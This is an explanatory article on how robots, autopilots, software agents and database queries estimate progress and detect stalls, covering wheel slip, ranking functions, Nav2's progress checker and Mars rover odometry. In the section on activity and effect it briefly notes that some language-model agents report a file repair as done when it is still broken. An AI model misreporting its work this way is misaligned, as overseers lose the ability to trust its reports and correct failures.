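# How autonomous systems estimate and report progress toward goals, including when they are stalled

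## What progress, delay and stalling mean for a machine

In robotics and automation, progress estimation means tracking how far a machine has come toward its goal and how much is left. Robots, vehicles, spacecraft, autopilots and software agents all need some form of it because their tasks take time and a person is responsible for the result. That person, the operator, supervises the system and can intervene, but is often busy with something else. The operator's ability to intervene at the right moment therefore depends on how well the system measures its progress and what it reports.

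In December 2022, NPR's *Icy weather in Cambridge, England, interferes with delivery robot's path* reported that Graham Smith, out walking in the snow, had found a delivery robot stuck on an icy curb with its wheels "spinning like crazy". Its motors were running and its battery was presumably draining, but it was making no progress toward its destination. Smith helped it get moving again. NPR didn't report whether a remote operator had noticed the problem.

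Let *r* be the remaining work, which for this robot is the distance left on its route to the customer. The robot's progress estimate is its current estimate of *r*, or of the share of the trip it has completed. The other basic terms describe how *r* changes over time.

| State | What happens to *r* | On the way to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | *r* falls | The robot rolls along the pavement |
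| Delay | *r* falls more slowly than expected | Snow halves the robot's speed |
| Stall | *r* does not fall, though the system keeps running | The wheels spin on the curb |
| Struggle | *r* falls, but only through unusual effort | The robot climbs the curb on its sixth try, motors near their limit |
| Regression | *r* rises | The robot slides back down the slope it had just climbed |

(Pilots use "stall" for a wing's loss of lift. That is an aerodynamic stall, and has nothing to do with the stall in the table.)

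A machine can't apply any of these definitions until someone fills in the details. A stall needs a time window, because otherwise a wheel that slips for half a second would count as one. A delay needs an expected pace, which can change over time. Lee (2026) reported in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* that Woowa Brothers, which runs delivery robots in Seoul for the food platform Baemin, cut the time from dispatch to pickup by 17 percent between March 2025 and October 2026, while the average trip distance grew by 17 percent. Time per kilometre therefore fell by about 29 percent, so a trip at a normal pace for March 2025 would now count as delayed.

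Struggle, by contrast, can't be detected from *r* alone. A robot that needs six tries to climb a curb may still arrive on time, and anyone who looks only at the map will think the trip went smoothly. To detect struggle, a system has to measure effort as well as progress, and it needs a rough estimate of how much effort is normal.

### Activity and effect

The robot on the curb was very active but had no effect. Activity is what the machine does, such as sending commands, turning wheels or taking steps. Effect is a change in the world of the kind the task calls for. The two usually occur together so reliably that activity is a decent proxy for effect, and activity is much easier to measure because the machine produces the signal itself.

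An indirect measure of progress can be wrong even when it is calculated correctly. A wheeled robot can estimate distance by counting wheel turns and multiplying by the wheel's circumference. If the circumference is 60 centimetres, a hundred turns make 60 metres on dry pavement. If the wheel spins in place on ice, the robot still logs 60 metres after a hundred turns. The estimate assumes that a turning wheel grips the ground, and the robot cannot detect slipping from the wheel count alone.

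A language-model agent, which is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop, can be active without making progress. It can run forty commands and leave the file it was supposed to repair as broken as before. Some agents then report the repair as done.

Smith had no access to the robot's log, but he could see that the robot wasn't moving. In *With a Little Help of Humans*, Dobrosovestnova, Schwaninger and Weiss (2022) used street observation, their own experience and online posts to study how people in Tallinn helped commercial delivery robots stuck in snow. They concluded that such help is a reasonable way to get robots through trouble in uncontrolled places, but they also raised ethical questions about a commercial service that depends partly on passersby. Relying on passersby is also a poor way to learn about stalls, since it works only where somebody happens to walk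 past.

The distinction also matters for published statistics. According to Lee's headline, the Seoul robots complete 99.2 percent of journeys without human help, but the figure in the article is a share of distance travelled. Distance is a poor measure of stalls because a stalled robot covers none. If a robot spins for twenty minutes until an operator backs it two metres off the ice, the episode adds only two metres to the distance driven with human help. The fleet drives more than 7,000 kilometres a month on its own, so the remaining 0.8 percent is about 56 kilometres. The 99.2 percent figure is a good measure of how much of the driving the software does, but interventions per delivery is a better measure of how often deliveries get into trouble. Lee reports only that this rate has fallen to about one-eighth of its initial level. Kim Byung-oh, who heads the company's robotics lab, told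 Lee that getting a robot to move and completing a delivery had turned out to be "two entirely different challenges".

### Measuring, judging and reporting

To get help, a stuck robot has to measure its progress, judge whether that progress is acceptable, and report the judgment to someone who can free it. Any of these steps can fail while the other two work.

A robot counts its wheel turns and calculates that it has travelled 60 metres. It compares that distance with its schedule and reports "on time" to the operator. The robot compared correctly and reported the result faithfully, but its distance measurement was wrong, and that error carried through to its report.

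Even with a perfect position sensor, the robot would measure zero progress both when waiting at a red light and when stuck on the icy curb. Zero progress is expected at the light but means trouble on the curb, and a better sensor will not separate the two cases. The robot needs some representation of what should be happening at that point in the trip. Without one, it will either call an operator to every crossing or treat being stuck as a normal wait and stay on the curb indefinitely.

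Reporting can also fail when the system has tracked its progress correctly. The software may register that its last nine attempts at the curb failed, then start a tenth without alerting anyone. Its designers may have intended this to help, since a retry gets past most obstacles and operators dislike interruptions.

Engineers often use a separate program, called a runtime monitor, to judge how a system is doing. The monitor watches the system as it works, computes a score for how badly the run seems to be going, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. This threshold is hard to set, because a low one catches trouble early but raises the false alarm rate (the share of successful runs in which the monitor raises an alarm), while a high one delays the alarm until little can be done. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a report to NASA on airline cockpits,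 Woods and Sarter (1998) complained that simple threshold alarms tend to come too late or too early, and asked for warnings that build up in stages instead.

Detecting stalls matters more as each person oversees more machines. Lee reports that one remote operator in Seoul used to oversee two or three robots and can now oversee more than 20. The company credits a change in its monitoring system, which now gives operators a specific task when a robot needs help instead of requiring them to watch every robot continuously. This is a sensible use of their time, but if a robot stalls without triggering an alarm, quite possibly nobody is watching it.

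### Progress appraisal

*Progress Appraisal as a Challenging Element of Coordination* (Feltovich, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2008) examines what it takes to judge progress well in teams that mix people with robots and software. Progress appraisal means assessing how an activity is going so that others who depend on it can adjust. The paper is an essay with a field demonstration, and it presents its proposals as goals rather than existing machine capabilities. It is valuable for its careful analysis of what judging progress involves.

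Progress is always relative to somebody's aims. In the fifth inning of a baseball game, both teams agree on how much of the game remains but disagree about how well it is going, since one of them is losing. Two players on the same team may also disagree, because each is concerned with a different part of the game. A commentary on Kosovo gives a grimmer example. Before the pogrom of March 2004, United Nations officers who monitored relations between ethnic groups saw progress because displaced Serbs were returning and the police force was taking in more minority members. Other signs, including some in the elected assembly, pointed toward a breaking point. The officers' indicators were improving, but they covered only part of what mattered.

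For a machine, this means that somebody always has to choose *r*. Route length is a fair choice for the robot's navigation software but a worse one for the customer, who cares when dinner arrives and whether it is still warm. Feltovich and colleagues acknowledge that progress is far easier to measure in some tasks than in others. Closing a known distance to a target gives a fairly objective measure. Combining several uncertain estimates, perhaps from people with different ideas of what the activity is for, does not, and they expected tasks of this kind to be a "daunting problem".

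Time can be a constraint (thirty minutes to finish), a planning factor (with thirty minutes, use the quick method) or an indicator, as when a job has taken so long that it clearly won't be done by the deadline. The source of the deadline also matters. Some deadlines are fixed in advance, like the closing date for a grant proposal. Others depend on a colleague's progress, as when one author cannot write until another has analysed the data. Outside events can also impose a deadline without notice. For example, a pilot waved off from the planned landing site has to find another that the plane can reach on its remaining fuel. Some results also go out of date. A photograph of an active battlefield stops being useful sooner than a weather report, and a geological survey stays useful longer than either.

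A ten-minute delay can be harmless or can make the whole task worthless, and the machine's own log will look the same in both cases. The more tightly one party's work is linked to another's, the less time there is to notice a problem and adjust.

Feltovich and colleagues then describe what speeds an activity up, slows it down or shows how it is going. Their example is a traveller called Joe, who has a series of small misfortunes, a few of which apply directly to robots.

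The most useful sign of progress is a landmark, an intermediate result or event that should appear if the task is going well. For example, if Joe is driving from the airport to the hotel and thinks he should have reached the bridge on his map by now, he suspects a wrong turn and starts checking street signs. For a machine, a landmark might be a completed step in a plan, a result that the task requires, a normal interval between two events, or a normal rate of fuel use. Landmarks partly avoid the icy-curb problem, because spinning wheels do not bring a car closer to a bridge. However, they require familiarity with the task, because a system can notice that a landmark is missing only if it expected one.

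A progress estimate can overlook resource limits entirely. Joe runs out of petrol and can't call for help because his phone battery is dead. Similarly, a robot that spins its wheels for long enough can be left with too little charge to finish the trip or call for help.

Obstacles come from outside the agent, like a closed motorway exit, whereas mistakes result from its own choices. The agent should re-estimate the time remaining after either one. How much a mistake delays the agent depends largely on how soon someone notices it. A traveler who turns the wrong way out of an airport restroom can walk back to the gate at an ordinary pace if he notices within a few steps, but would have to hurry if he noticed a minute later.

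The list also covers communication, knowledge of the task, rules, conflicting duties and changes of plan, and its compilers do not claim that it is complete. Another item is the progress of other people's activities. For example, Joe's flight is running late, so he calls the colleague who is going to share a rental car with him. The delay is short, and the colleague decides to eat something and wait. If the delay had been long, they might have travelled separately. The colleague needed Joe's estimate of how late he would be to make this choice, because "I'm late" would not have been enough.

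### Strong, silent systems

Feltovich and colleagues studied progress because machines were bad at judging and reporting their own. They observe that a machine may have extremely detailed data about its internal functions and still be unable to determine what its present state implies for the next ten minutes, or which conditions around it will affect the work. People who depend on such machines had long complained that the machines fail without warning or report trouble too late for anyone to fix it.

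Sarter, Woods and Billings, who studied how pilots work with cockpit automation, used the phrase "strong, silent systems" for automation that has the authority to do a great deal by itself but gives little feedback while doing it. In practice, such a system has two modes, fully automatic and fully manual. The human has almost nothing to do until the automation suddenly fails, and then has far too much to do, starting with working out what has been going on.

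Woods and Sarter drew on surveys, incident reports and simulator studies as well as conversations with pilots. They found that when crews had misunderstood what the autopilot would do, they generally discovered it from the aircraft's unexpected behavior, such as flying past the point where its descent should have begun, rather than from the displays meant to inform them.

Silence from the automation does the most harm when the automation is having trouble. It can compensate for a growing problem, such as uneven lift from ice on the wings, and hold the aircraft steady until it nears the limit of what it can correct. The flight looks normal until then, so the crew takes over late and unprepared. Woods and Sarter compare this with a good human team, in which the person at the controls would mention that holding course was taking more and more effort. They want the automation to signal when it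 has trouble doing its job or can do it only by extreme action, but not every time it acts, which would be constant noise.

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human factors standard, lists minimum requirements for an automated system. These include informing the user of its mode and intent and of any "failure or degradation", and degradation is fairly close to struggle. None of the minimum requirements concerns how much of a task remains or whether the task is running late. A decade later, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues still complained about smart machines that cannot tell people what they are doing, why, or when they will finish.

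Feltovich and colleagues describe a demonstration in which two people and seven robots surveyed a port and searched for an intruder. The rules required a robot to send notice when it completed, aborted or failed at an action. The group also wanted robots to report that they were "struggling or delayed" while an action was still under way, and was working on several examples of this.

Delay and struggle are harder for a robot to report than completion or an abort. Completing and aborting a task are events in the robot's own program, which can send a message when it reaches the relevant line of code. No such line marks the moment the robot falls behind, so to report a delay it needs an expected pace to compare itself with. To report a struggle, it needs a record of normal effort. Both also require a measure of progress that doesn't go up when the wheels spin in place.

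## Ways to measure how far along a task is

A delivery robot sets out on a 100 m route to a customer's door. After 60 m it meets a barrier across the pavement, and its planner finds a detour that reaches the door in another 80 m. The robot has now covered 60 m of a 140 m trip, so its progress by distance drops from 60% to 43%, even though it has made no mistake and is still in the same place.

Whether the figure drops, and how far, depends on the measure. Let *d* be the distance covered, *v* the speed and *r*, as before, the distance remaining. Suppose the robot normally travels at 1 m/s and uses one unit of charge per metre. Its planned route has five landmarks: a gate, a post box, a crossing, a footbridge and the customer's door. The robot has passed the first three, and the barrier closes the footbridge.

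| Measure | Formula | Just before the barrier | With the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of distance | *d* / (*d* + *r*) | 60% | 43% |
| Landmark count | landmarks reached / landmarks planned | 60% (3 of 5) | 60% with the old list, 43% (3 of 7) with a new one |
| Resource use | charge used / charge expected for the whole trip | 60% | 43% |
| Time to completion | *r* / *v* | 40 s | 80 s |

The share of distance is only as accurate as the robot's value for *r*. If the robot measures *r* as a straight line to the door, the barrier doesn't change the reading, and a detour that first leads away from the door looks like lost progress. A designer could instead compare *r* with the length of the original route, using 1 − *r*/100, and progress would then fall to 20%. This version ignores the 60 m the robot has covered and counts only the 20 m reduction in the distance left since the start, which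 is arguably what the customer cares about. Some tasks, such as folding a shirt, have no route at all, so a robot may have to learn to estimate its progress from camera images.

A landmark count depends on whether someone updates the list. With the old list, the robot's count stays at 60% throughout the detour and reaches only 80% at the customer's door, because the robot never crossed the footbridge. With a new list that replaces the bridge with an underpass, a car park and a second crossing, the count drops to 3 of 7, or about 43%. Landmarks also take different amounts of time to reach. Feltovich and colleagues would reasonably count the first step of a two-step plan as progress, but "50% done" is a poor description if the first step takes a minute and the second takes an hour. The task lists that language-model agents keep have the same weakness.

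Resource use measures effort. Suppose the robot had spun its wheels on a curb and used 40 extra units of charge before it reached the barrier. It would have used all 100 units expected for the trip with 40 m still to go on the old route, so the share of charge used would be useless as a measure of progress. Comparing the charge used with the charge expected by that point is more informative. Using 100 units where 60 would be normal is a good sign that the robot has had trouble.

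An estimate of the time remaining depends on which speed it uses. Suppose the robot waits at the barrier for 20 seconds while its planner works. At its normal speed, the 80 m detour will take 80 seconds. At its average speed since the start, which is now 0.75 m/s, it will take 107 seconds. At its average speed over the last 20 seconds, which is zero, the robot will never arrive. Each estimate assumes that the future will resemble some part of the past. In *GSLPI*, Li, Nehme and Naughton tested the two earliest published progress indicators for database queries in one commercial system. The indicators made very similar errors because both assumed that work would continue at a uniform speed.

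### Ranking functions

In computer science, a ranking function is a measure of progress that cannot stall. Programmers use it to prove that a loop eventually stops. It assigns a value to every state of the program, and that value must fall with every pass through the loop but cannot fall forever. According to *Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs* (2025), the method goes back to Alan Turing in the late 1940s, and Robert Floyd popularised it in 1967.

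Both conditions matter. A robot whose wheels spin on ice violates the first, since it takes steps but *r* doesn't change. A robot that covers half the remaining distance with each move violates the second, because it has 40 m to go, then 20, then 10, and never arrives. Whole numbers from zero upward avoid this problem because they can't keep decreasing forever. They also limit how many passes a loop has left. If the value is now 12 and drops by at least one per pass, at most 12 passes remain. *Ranking Functions for Size-Change Termination II* (2009) notes that a ranking function provides a progress measure and could help to bound a program's running time.

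Even when a loop stops, the obvious quantity often isn't a ranking function. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loop that runs while *x* is positive, and on each pass subtracts *y* from *x* and then adds 1 to *y*. If *x* starts at 5 and *y* at −2, *x* takes the values 5, 7, 8, 8, 7, 5, 2 and −2. It rises before it falls, much as the robot's remaining distance does. No single linear formula in *x* and *y* works as a ranking function here, but a two-phase function does, in which −*y* falls until *y* is positive and *x* falls from then on.

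Another solution is to rank pairs of numbers the way a dictionary orders words, so that the second number counts only when the first is tied. For the robot, the pair could be the number of closures it has yet to discover and the metres remaining. If the route network has exactly one closure, finding the barrier changes the pair from (1, 40) to (0, 80). The new pair is lower in dictionary order, so by this measure the robot has made progress.

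This works only if somebody knows the maximum number of closures and every movement shortens the remaining route by some minimum amount. New roadworks can break the first condition, and ice breaks the second. The pair also doesn't limit the length of the trip, because the remaining route can grow by any distance when the closure count drops from 1 to 0.

Every deterministic program that stops has some ranking function, but no general method can always find one, because no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program stops. In practice the search often succeeds. Li and colleagues had a language model propose ranking functions and a separate verifier check them, which produced verified functions for 333 of 358 C programs known to terminate. Those programs came with complete rules for what happens at each step, but a street has no such rules, since pedestrians, ice and other people's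 building work all affect what happens next.

Even a firm limit on the number of closures leaves a lot of uncertainty about how far a robot will have to travel. In the Canadian Traveller Problem, a traveller crosses a network in which up to *k* links are closed and learns of each closure only on reaching it. Chernyshev, Marin and Pyrko (2026), in *Tight asymptotic competitive ratio for the Canadian Traveller Problem on unit-weighted grids*, cite a proof that no deterministic strategy can guarantee a trip shorter than 2*k* + 1 times the best open route. With one closure, the factor is three. If there are two separate 100 m routes and the first one the robot tries is closed at its far end, the robot travels 100 m out, 100 m back and 100 m along the other route.

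One of their street layouts also exposes a serious flaw in the share of distance, which can rise even as the remaining distance grows. The destination is three blocks away, and a five-block route in the other direction is open the whole time. The robot always replans the shortest route from where it stands, but one cross-street after another turns out to be closed. At the first closed cross-street, the robot has covered 1 block and expects 4 more, so its progress is 20%. At the tenth, it has covered 10 blocks and expects 13 more, so its progress is 43%.

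### Effort and effects in a software agent

*Quantifying the Completeness of Goals in BDI Agent Systems* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2014) proposed measuring effort and accomplishment separately. BDI (belief-desire-intention) agents are software agents with beliefs about the world, goals, and a library of plans for reaching them. They normally treat a goal as either complete or incomplete, which is too coarse when two goals conflict, or when an agent is running out of daylight and has to decide what to cut short.

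Their example is a simulated Mars rover that must study a rock, drive to a canyon, identify a target there and study that too. The effort measure takes each resource, divides the amount used by the amount used plus the amount still needed, and averages the results:

completeness by resources = average of [used / (used + still needed)]

The rover can study a rock with a drill or a thermal imaging device, so the resources it still needs are uncertain. Thangarajah and colleagues therefore calculate completeness twice, using the minimum and maximum that the remaining work could require. After the first rock, the rover has drilled once and used 40 units of memory and 150 seconds. At the minimum, it still needs 120 units of memory and 480 seconds but no more drilling, so the task is 49.6% complete. At the maximum, it needs to drill once more and use 150 units of memory and 860 seconds, so the task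 is 28.6% complete.

The drill has far too much influence on these numbers. In the case with the lowest resource use, the drill counts as 100% in the average because the rover has finished drilling, while memory and time alone would average about 24%. *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022), an extended version of the work, lets a designer weight the resources but gives no rule for choosing the weights.

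The accomplishment measure looks at the effects that the goal calls for:

completeness by effects = average of [(current value − starting value) / (target value − starting value)]

A rover surveying a canyon needs a list of targets and a measurement of one target. Once it has the list, the survey is 50% complete. If the calculation also includes positioning the rover's arm, which every plan requires, the figure is 33%. If it includes effects that only some plans produce, the figure is 20%. All three figures describe the same moment, so a percentage means little unless the reader knows what was counted.

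Harland and colleagues consider effects the more direct measure of progress. They rejected a count of actions because it would count driving to a new location the same as switching on a light. Time could serve as another resource, but only if the designer supplies the expected duration of each action or plan.

Their longest example includes a fall much like the robot's. After the rover has identified its canyon target, it is 88.6% complete by resources if the task uses as little as possible and 48.8% if it uses as much as possible. The rover then chooses to drill. Before it does any further work, the lowest-use figure falls to 58.3% and the highest-use figure rises to 53.2%. Most of the fall is an artefact of the averaging, because the drill enters the lowest-use average at 0%, while the memory share stays at 88% and the time share drops only from 89% to 87%. But the gap between the two figures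 also shrinks from 40 points to 5, which reflects a real change, because the rover has settled which plan it will use.

Discovering more work also lowers the estimate. The rover has a standing goal to keep its battery above 30% while priority targets remain. When it has finished the rock and only "the canyon" is left on its list, it has completed one of two targets, so this goal is 50% of the way to being unnecessary. The rover then finds four targets in the canyon, which means it has completed one of five, and the figure drops to 20%.

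Harland and colleagues demonstrated all this in a small Prolog program and did not test it on a working robot. The designer has to supply the resource estimates, and the calculations assume that the current plans will succeed. The method doesn't yet account for the wear on a drill bit from a failed attempt, or for wind moving a rock after the arm is in position.

### Progress bars for database queries

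Progress is easier to measure for a database query than for a rover, because the system knows how large its tables are and outside conditions such as wind don't affect them. But Chaudhuri, Kaushik and Ramamurthy (2005), in *When Can We Trust Progress Estimators for SQL Queries?*, found that progress estimates for queries can still be arbitrarily bad. They define progress as work done divided by total work, where one unit of work is one request for the next row of data by any step in the query. The system can count the work done, but the total is hard to determine.

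Suppose a query reads a table of 1,000 rows and looks up matches for some of them in a second table of 10,000 rows. It has read 900 rows and found no matches. If the next row has no matches either, the whole query will take about 1,000 units of work and is 90% complete. If the next row matches 9,000 rows in the second table, the query will take about 10,000 units and is 9% complete. The 900 rows already read are identical in both cases, and so are the database's summary statistics, which are too coarse to reveal a single unusual row, so no formula can tell the two cases apart. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that in the worst case no estimator can guarantee anything better than "between 0% and 100%".

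The best available response is to limit the damage. Their "safe" estimator uses the lowest and highest totals that are still possible:

safe estimate = work done / √(lowest total × highest total)

For the query above, this gives about 28%, which is too low by a factor of 3.2 if the next row is harmless and too high by the same factor if it isn't. No estimator can guarantee a smaller factor. By the same method, a robot that has covered 60 m and knows its trip will be either 100 m or 140 m would report 51%, which is off by a factor of less than 1.2 either way.

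Other estimators do much better under suitable conditions. The simplest reports the share of input rows read so far, the database equivalent of the share of distance. It is accurate on average if the rows arrive in random order, and it settles quickly if each row takes about the same work. On one benchmark query with very even rows, its average error was below 1%. Another estimator divides the work done by the lowest possible total. It never underestimates progress, and it overestimates by at most a factor equal to the average work per input row. Across 21 benchmark queries, this average ranged from 1.001 to 2.782 and was usually below 1.2, so the guarantee is often strong.

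How the database executes the query also matters. If it reads both tables in full instead of looking up matches row by row, the total can vary much less. In a test that Chaudhuri and colleagues designed to be difficult, this change cut the simplest estimator's largest error from 49.5% to 19.2% and the safe estimator's from 25.2% to 8.2%.

A database can't reliably determine whether it is in one of the good cases, because an unread row that would ruin the estimate would also ruin any check on it. Using the safe formula everywhere isn't a good solution either, since on one easy query it was still off by 20% at the end, while the simplest estimator was almost exact. König, Ding and colleagues (2012), in *A Statistical Approach Towards Robust Progress Estimation*, found that every existing technique performed poorly on a significant fraction of queries, and they used a statistical model to choose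 among the techniques. This approach is sensible, but it relies on new queries resembling old ones.

Similarly, the share of the distance the robot has covered is a good guide to its progress if the last 40 m are like the first 60 m, but the robot can't confirm that until it gets there.

### Why an honest estimate can go down

People dislike progress bars that run backwards. A designer could easily prevent this by holding the robot's display at 60% until the true figure catches up, which happens at 84 m on a 140 m trip. But the robot would then travel 24 m along the detour with a frozen display, and to the operator it would look just like a robot stuck on a curb. The display would also hide the delay when a warning to the customer would be most useful.

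The drop to 43% corrects the earlier estimate and does not mean the robot lost progress. If the barrier was already there when the robot set out, the distance remaining from that spot was always 80 m, not 40 m. Leaving the estimate unchanged would keep the error.

Reporting a range makes such corrections less surprising. If the robot's map marks the footbridge as sometimes closed and includes the detour, the robot can report "43% to 60%" as it approaches. When it reaches the barrier, its estimate becomes 43%, the low end of that range. Similarly, the rover's best-case estimate fell by about 30 points, but its new range of 53% to 58% was inside the old range of 49% to 89%.

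A range can still be wrong. A second closure on the detour would push the robot's progress below 43%, and a designer who allows for every conceivable closure will end up with a range too wide to plan around. But an operator who sees "9% to 90%" at least knows not to promise a delivery time, whereas a single estimate of 60% would hide that uncertainty.

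## Detecting a stall with timers, movement checks and a second sensor

A delivery robot has been standing at a closed gate for ten minutes. It may still reach the customer, because someone could open the gate a minute from now, or after an hour or a week. An observer will know the robot has succeeded if it arrives, but no finite amount of watching can show that it never will.

In computer science, "the robot eventually arrives" is a liveness property, which means that no finite record of events can prove it false. Adding a deadline, as in "the robot arrives within 30 minutes", makes it a safety property, which a finite record can prove false. A stall detector can only test claims about a limited time, so someone has to give it a deadline or an expected rate of progress. An alarm means only that the robot missed the deadline or fell below the rate, and the robot may still arrive later.

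A closed, deterministic program that returns to exactly the same state, including everything in its memory, will repeat the same steps forever, so one repeated state is enough to prove that it is looping. Developers of software agents look for repeated commands for a similar reason. But a street never returns to exactly the same state, so a tenth attempt to get over a curb can succeed after nine have failed.

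A deadline for the whole trip is easy to set but detects stalls late. If the robot gets stuck two minutes into a trip with a 30-minute deadline, the alarm comes 28 minutes later. Most detectors therefore require some minimum progress within a shorter window, and the length of that window matters as much as the rate. Requiring 5 cm every second, 50 cm every 10 seconds or 5 m every 100 seconds demands the same average speed of 0.05 m/s. But the one-second window raises an alarm whenever the robot pauses for a dog, and a position error of a few centimetres could make a motionless robot seem to move. The 100-second window tolerates pauses, but the wheels can spin for more than a minute and a half before the alarm.

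### Heartbeats and livelock

Many systems already have another kind of timer, based on heartbeats. A heartbeat is a message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. If the messages stop, a supervising program treats the sender as crashed.

Nav2, an open-source navigation package for robots, divides its work among several servers, which are programs that each handle one task, such as planning a route or controlling the wheels. According to Nav2's *Navigation Concepts*, each server keeps a connection called a bond with a manager program. If a server crashes, the manager detects this through the bond and shuts the system down in an orderly way.

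A heartbeat is worth having, but it shows only that a program is running. It would not reveal that the robot on the icy curb is stalled, because the planner is still planning, the controller is sending commands and every program is running.

Livelock is especially hard to detect. In a livelock, programs or machines keep acting, often in response to one another, but none gets closer to finishing. Suppose two delivery robots meet in a narrow alley. Both move to the same side to let the other pass, find the way still blocked, and then both move to the other side. They could repeat this until their batteries run out. In a deadlock, each robot would stop and wait for the other to move. A simple motion sensor can detect a deadlock because the robots are standing still, but it would miss a livelock, in which they keep moving, replanning and sending normal heartbeats.

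A designer can add a progress estimate to the heartbeat, so the message reads "running, 40 m to go". The supervisor can then raise an alarm if the distance doesn't fall. This works only if the number tracks progress toward the goal. A count of control cycles or wheel turns would keep changing in the alley and on the ice, even when the system was making no progress.

### The progress checker in Nav2

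Nav2 also has a separate progress checker, which tests whether the robot is getting anywhere. The source code, Nav2's *simple_progress_checker.cpp*, is short enough to describe in full:

1. At the first check of a new task, store the robot's position and the time.
2. At each later check, measure the straight-line distance between the robot and the stored position.
3. If that distance is greater than a set radius, replace the stored position and time with the current ones. The robot passes.
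4. Otherwise, the robot passes until the time since the last stored position exceeds a set allowance, and then it fails.

As of May 2026, the defaults are a radius of 0.5 m and an allowance of 10 seconds. Nav2's 2026 Lyrical release keeps the same method and adds a check that rejects invalid changes to these settings.

The Nav2 controller runs this check in every control cycle, before it calculates the next command for the wheels. When the check fails, the controller logs "Failed to make progress", commands a speed of zero and returns an error code that other programs can act on.

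The defaults imply a minimum speed of 0.05 m/s. A robot moving at 0.04 m/s covers only 40 cm in 10 seconds, so the checker declares it stuck even if it is on course. A user, ninamwa (2020), had this problem after deliberately lowering a robot's speed, as described in *Configuring the progress checker in Navigation2*. The robot drove properly, but navigation failed because the controller found no progress. The documentation ninamwa quoted recommends a longer time allowance for slow robots, which solves the problem as long as someone adjusts it along with the speed.

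The opposite error is harder to fix. Suppose a robot shuttles between two points 0.6 m apart at 0.1 m/s, and the checker stores the robot's position at one end. After about 5 seconds the robot is more than 0.5 m away, so the checker stores a new position near the other end. The robot reaches the far point, turns back, and about 7 seconds after the last update is again more than 0.5 m from the stored position. The 10-second timer never runs out, so the robot can pass the check forever without getting closer to its goal. The robots in the alley would pass in the same way if their sidesteps were long enough.

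The checker allows this because it doesn't use the goal in its check. A robot that drives steadily in the wrong direction also passes. The controller calculates the distance left along the path and publishes it in the same control cycle, but the checker ignores that value.

It is reasonable to ignore the goal, because a detour like the one around the closed footbridge makes the remaining distance jump, and a checker that required the distance to fall might abort the detour. Nav2 does not restart the timer just because there is a new path. Doing so would also avoid aborting the detour, but Nav2's default setup can replan once a second, so a 10-second timer might never run out.

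A designer could solve this by keeping the movement check and adding a slower one, for example that the remaining distance must reach a new low every five minutes. The slower check would catch the shuttling robot, but it would also raise a false alarm on any detour that takes more than five minutes to bring the robot closer to its goal than before, so the time limit should be generous.

Turning causes a different false alarm. A robot that turns halfway round on the spot at 0.2 radians per second needs almost 16 seconds, during which its position doesn't change, so the basic checker would stop it partway through the turn. Nav2's *PoseProgressChecker* also counts rotation. By default, a robot passes if it moves 0.5 m or turns 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) within 10 seconds, so the turning robot would pass after 2.5 seconds. However, a robot swinging left and right in front of an obstacle can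 also keep passing forever, so this checker makes most sense for robots that often turn in tight spaces.

Both versions also depend on the position estimate they receive. *Navigation Concepts* lists lidar (laser ranging), radar, wheel encoders and motion sensors as possible sources, and notes that a typical robot combines several. With wheel encoders alone, the checker would not detect the robot's stall on the icy curb.

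### Aborting early or trying again

A failed check doesn't end the trip. Nav2 hands control to a behaviour tree, which is a structured set of rules for what the robot should try next. Nav2's *Detailed Behavior Tree Walkthrough* sets out the default sequence. The robot first clears its local map of obstacles, in case a sensor error has filled it with obstacles that don't exist, and tries to follow the path again. If that fails, it works through a list of four recovery actions and tries to navigate again after each one that succeeds:

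- clear both the local and the overall obstacle map
- turn 90 degrees on the spot
- wait 5 seconds
- back up 0.30 m

After the fourth action it starts the list again. The tree allows six retries before it reports failure.

These numbers determine how long a robot can be stuck before anyone else finds out. If every attempt ends with a failed progress check, the robot makes seven attempts, counting the original one. Each attempt includes two 10-second windows because the robot tries again with a cleared local map. The fourteen windows take 140 seconds, plus the time for the recovery actions. If the user raises the allowance from 10 to 30 seconds to suit a slow robot, the windows alone take seven minutes.

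A short allowance has a drawback too, because the robot may act when it only needs to wait. If two neighbours stop to chat and block the whole pavement, the check can fail after 10 seconds, and after about 40 seconds the robot may start turning on the spot next to their legs. The 5-second wait on the list is meant for such cases, but it comes after the turn.

If the control algorithm can't find a valid command, the controller can report the error without waiting for the progress timer, either immediately or after a tolerance period that the user sets. Reporting these errors separately is better than shortening the timer for everything, because the timer then only has to catch problems that no other part of the software can identify.

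Detecting a stall is also useless if the next program doesn't respond. In the user report *FollowPath doesn't fail*, marpeja (2022) described a stuck robot whose controller correctly logged "Failed to make progress" and aborted, but the behaviour tree never moved on to the recovery actions.

When recovery works, the final result can leave out the trouble the robot had on the way. In the walkthrough's example, a robot clears its maps, fails to turn, waits, backs up and finally reaches its goal. The tree returns "success", the same result as for a robot that drove straight there. The default tree doesn't call a person either, although *Navigation Concepts* suggests that developers add a message to an operator as a last resort.

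### Opportunity in the dune

Retrying can have much worse consequences on Mars than on a pavement. NASA's rovers Spirit and Opportunity landed there in January 2004. Their drivers on Earth usually sent commands once per sol (a Martian day, about 40 minutes longer than ours), and a radio signal took between 8 and 42 minutes to make the round trip, so the rovers had to detect by themselves when a drive went wrong.

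Opportunity estimated its position mainly by counting wheel turns (Biesiadecki, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2005, *Mars Exploration Rover Surface Operations*). This worked well on firm ground but badly on the sandy walls of the crater where the rover had landed. During one 12.5 m segment of its first attempt to leave the crater, the wheels slipped so much that the rover made no progress. SpaceNews described an earlier drive, in February 2004, when Opportunity got only halfway to a target up the slope although its computer estimated that it had reached the target.

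The rovers could also measure their actual movement. Maimone, Cheng and Matthies, in *Two Years of Visual Odometry on the Mars Exploration Rovers*, describe software that takes a pair of stereo images before and after a short move. It finds the same rocks and other features in both pairs and calculates from their shift how far the rover has travelled. In a test on Earth with up to 85% slip, the software's position error was less than 1% of the distance after 2.45 m, whereas the error of the estimate from wheel turns and motion sensors had passed 10% after 1.4 m.

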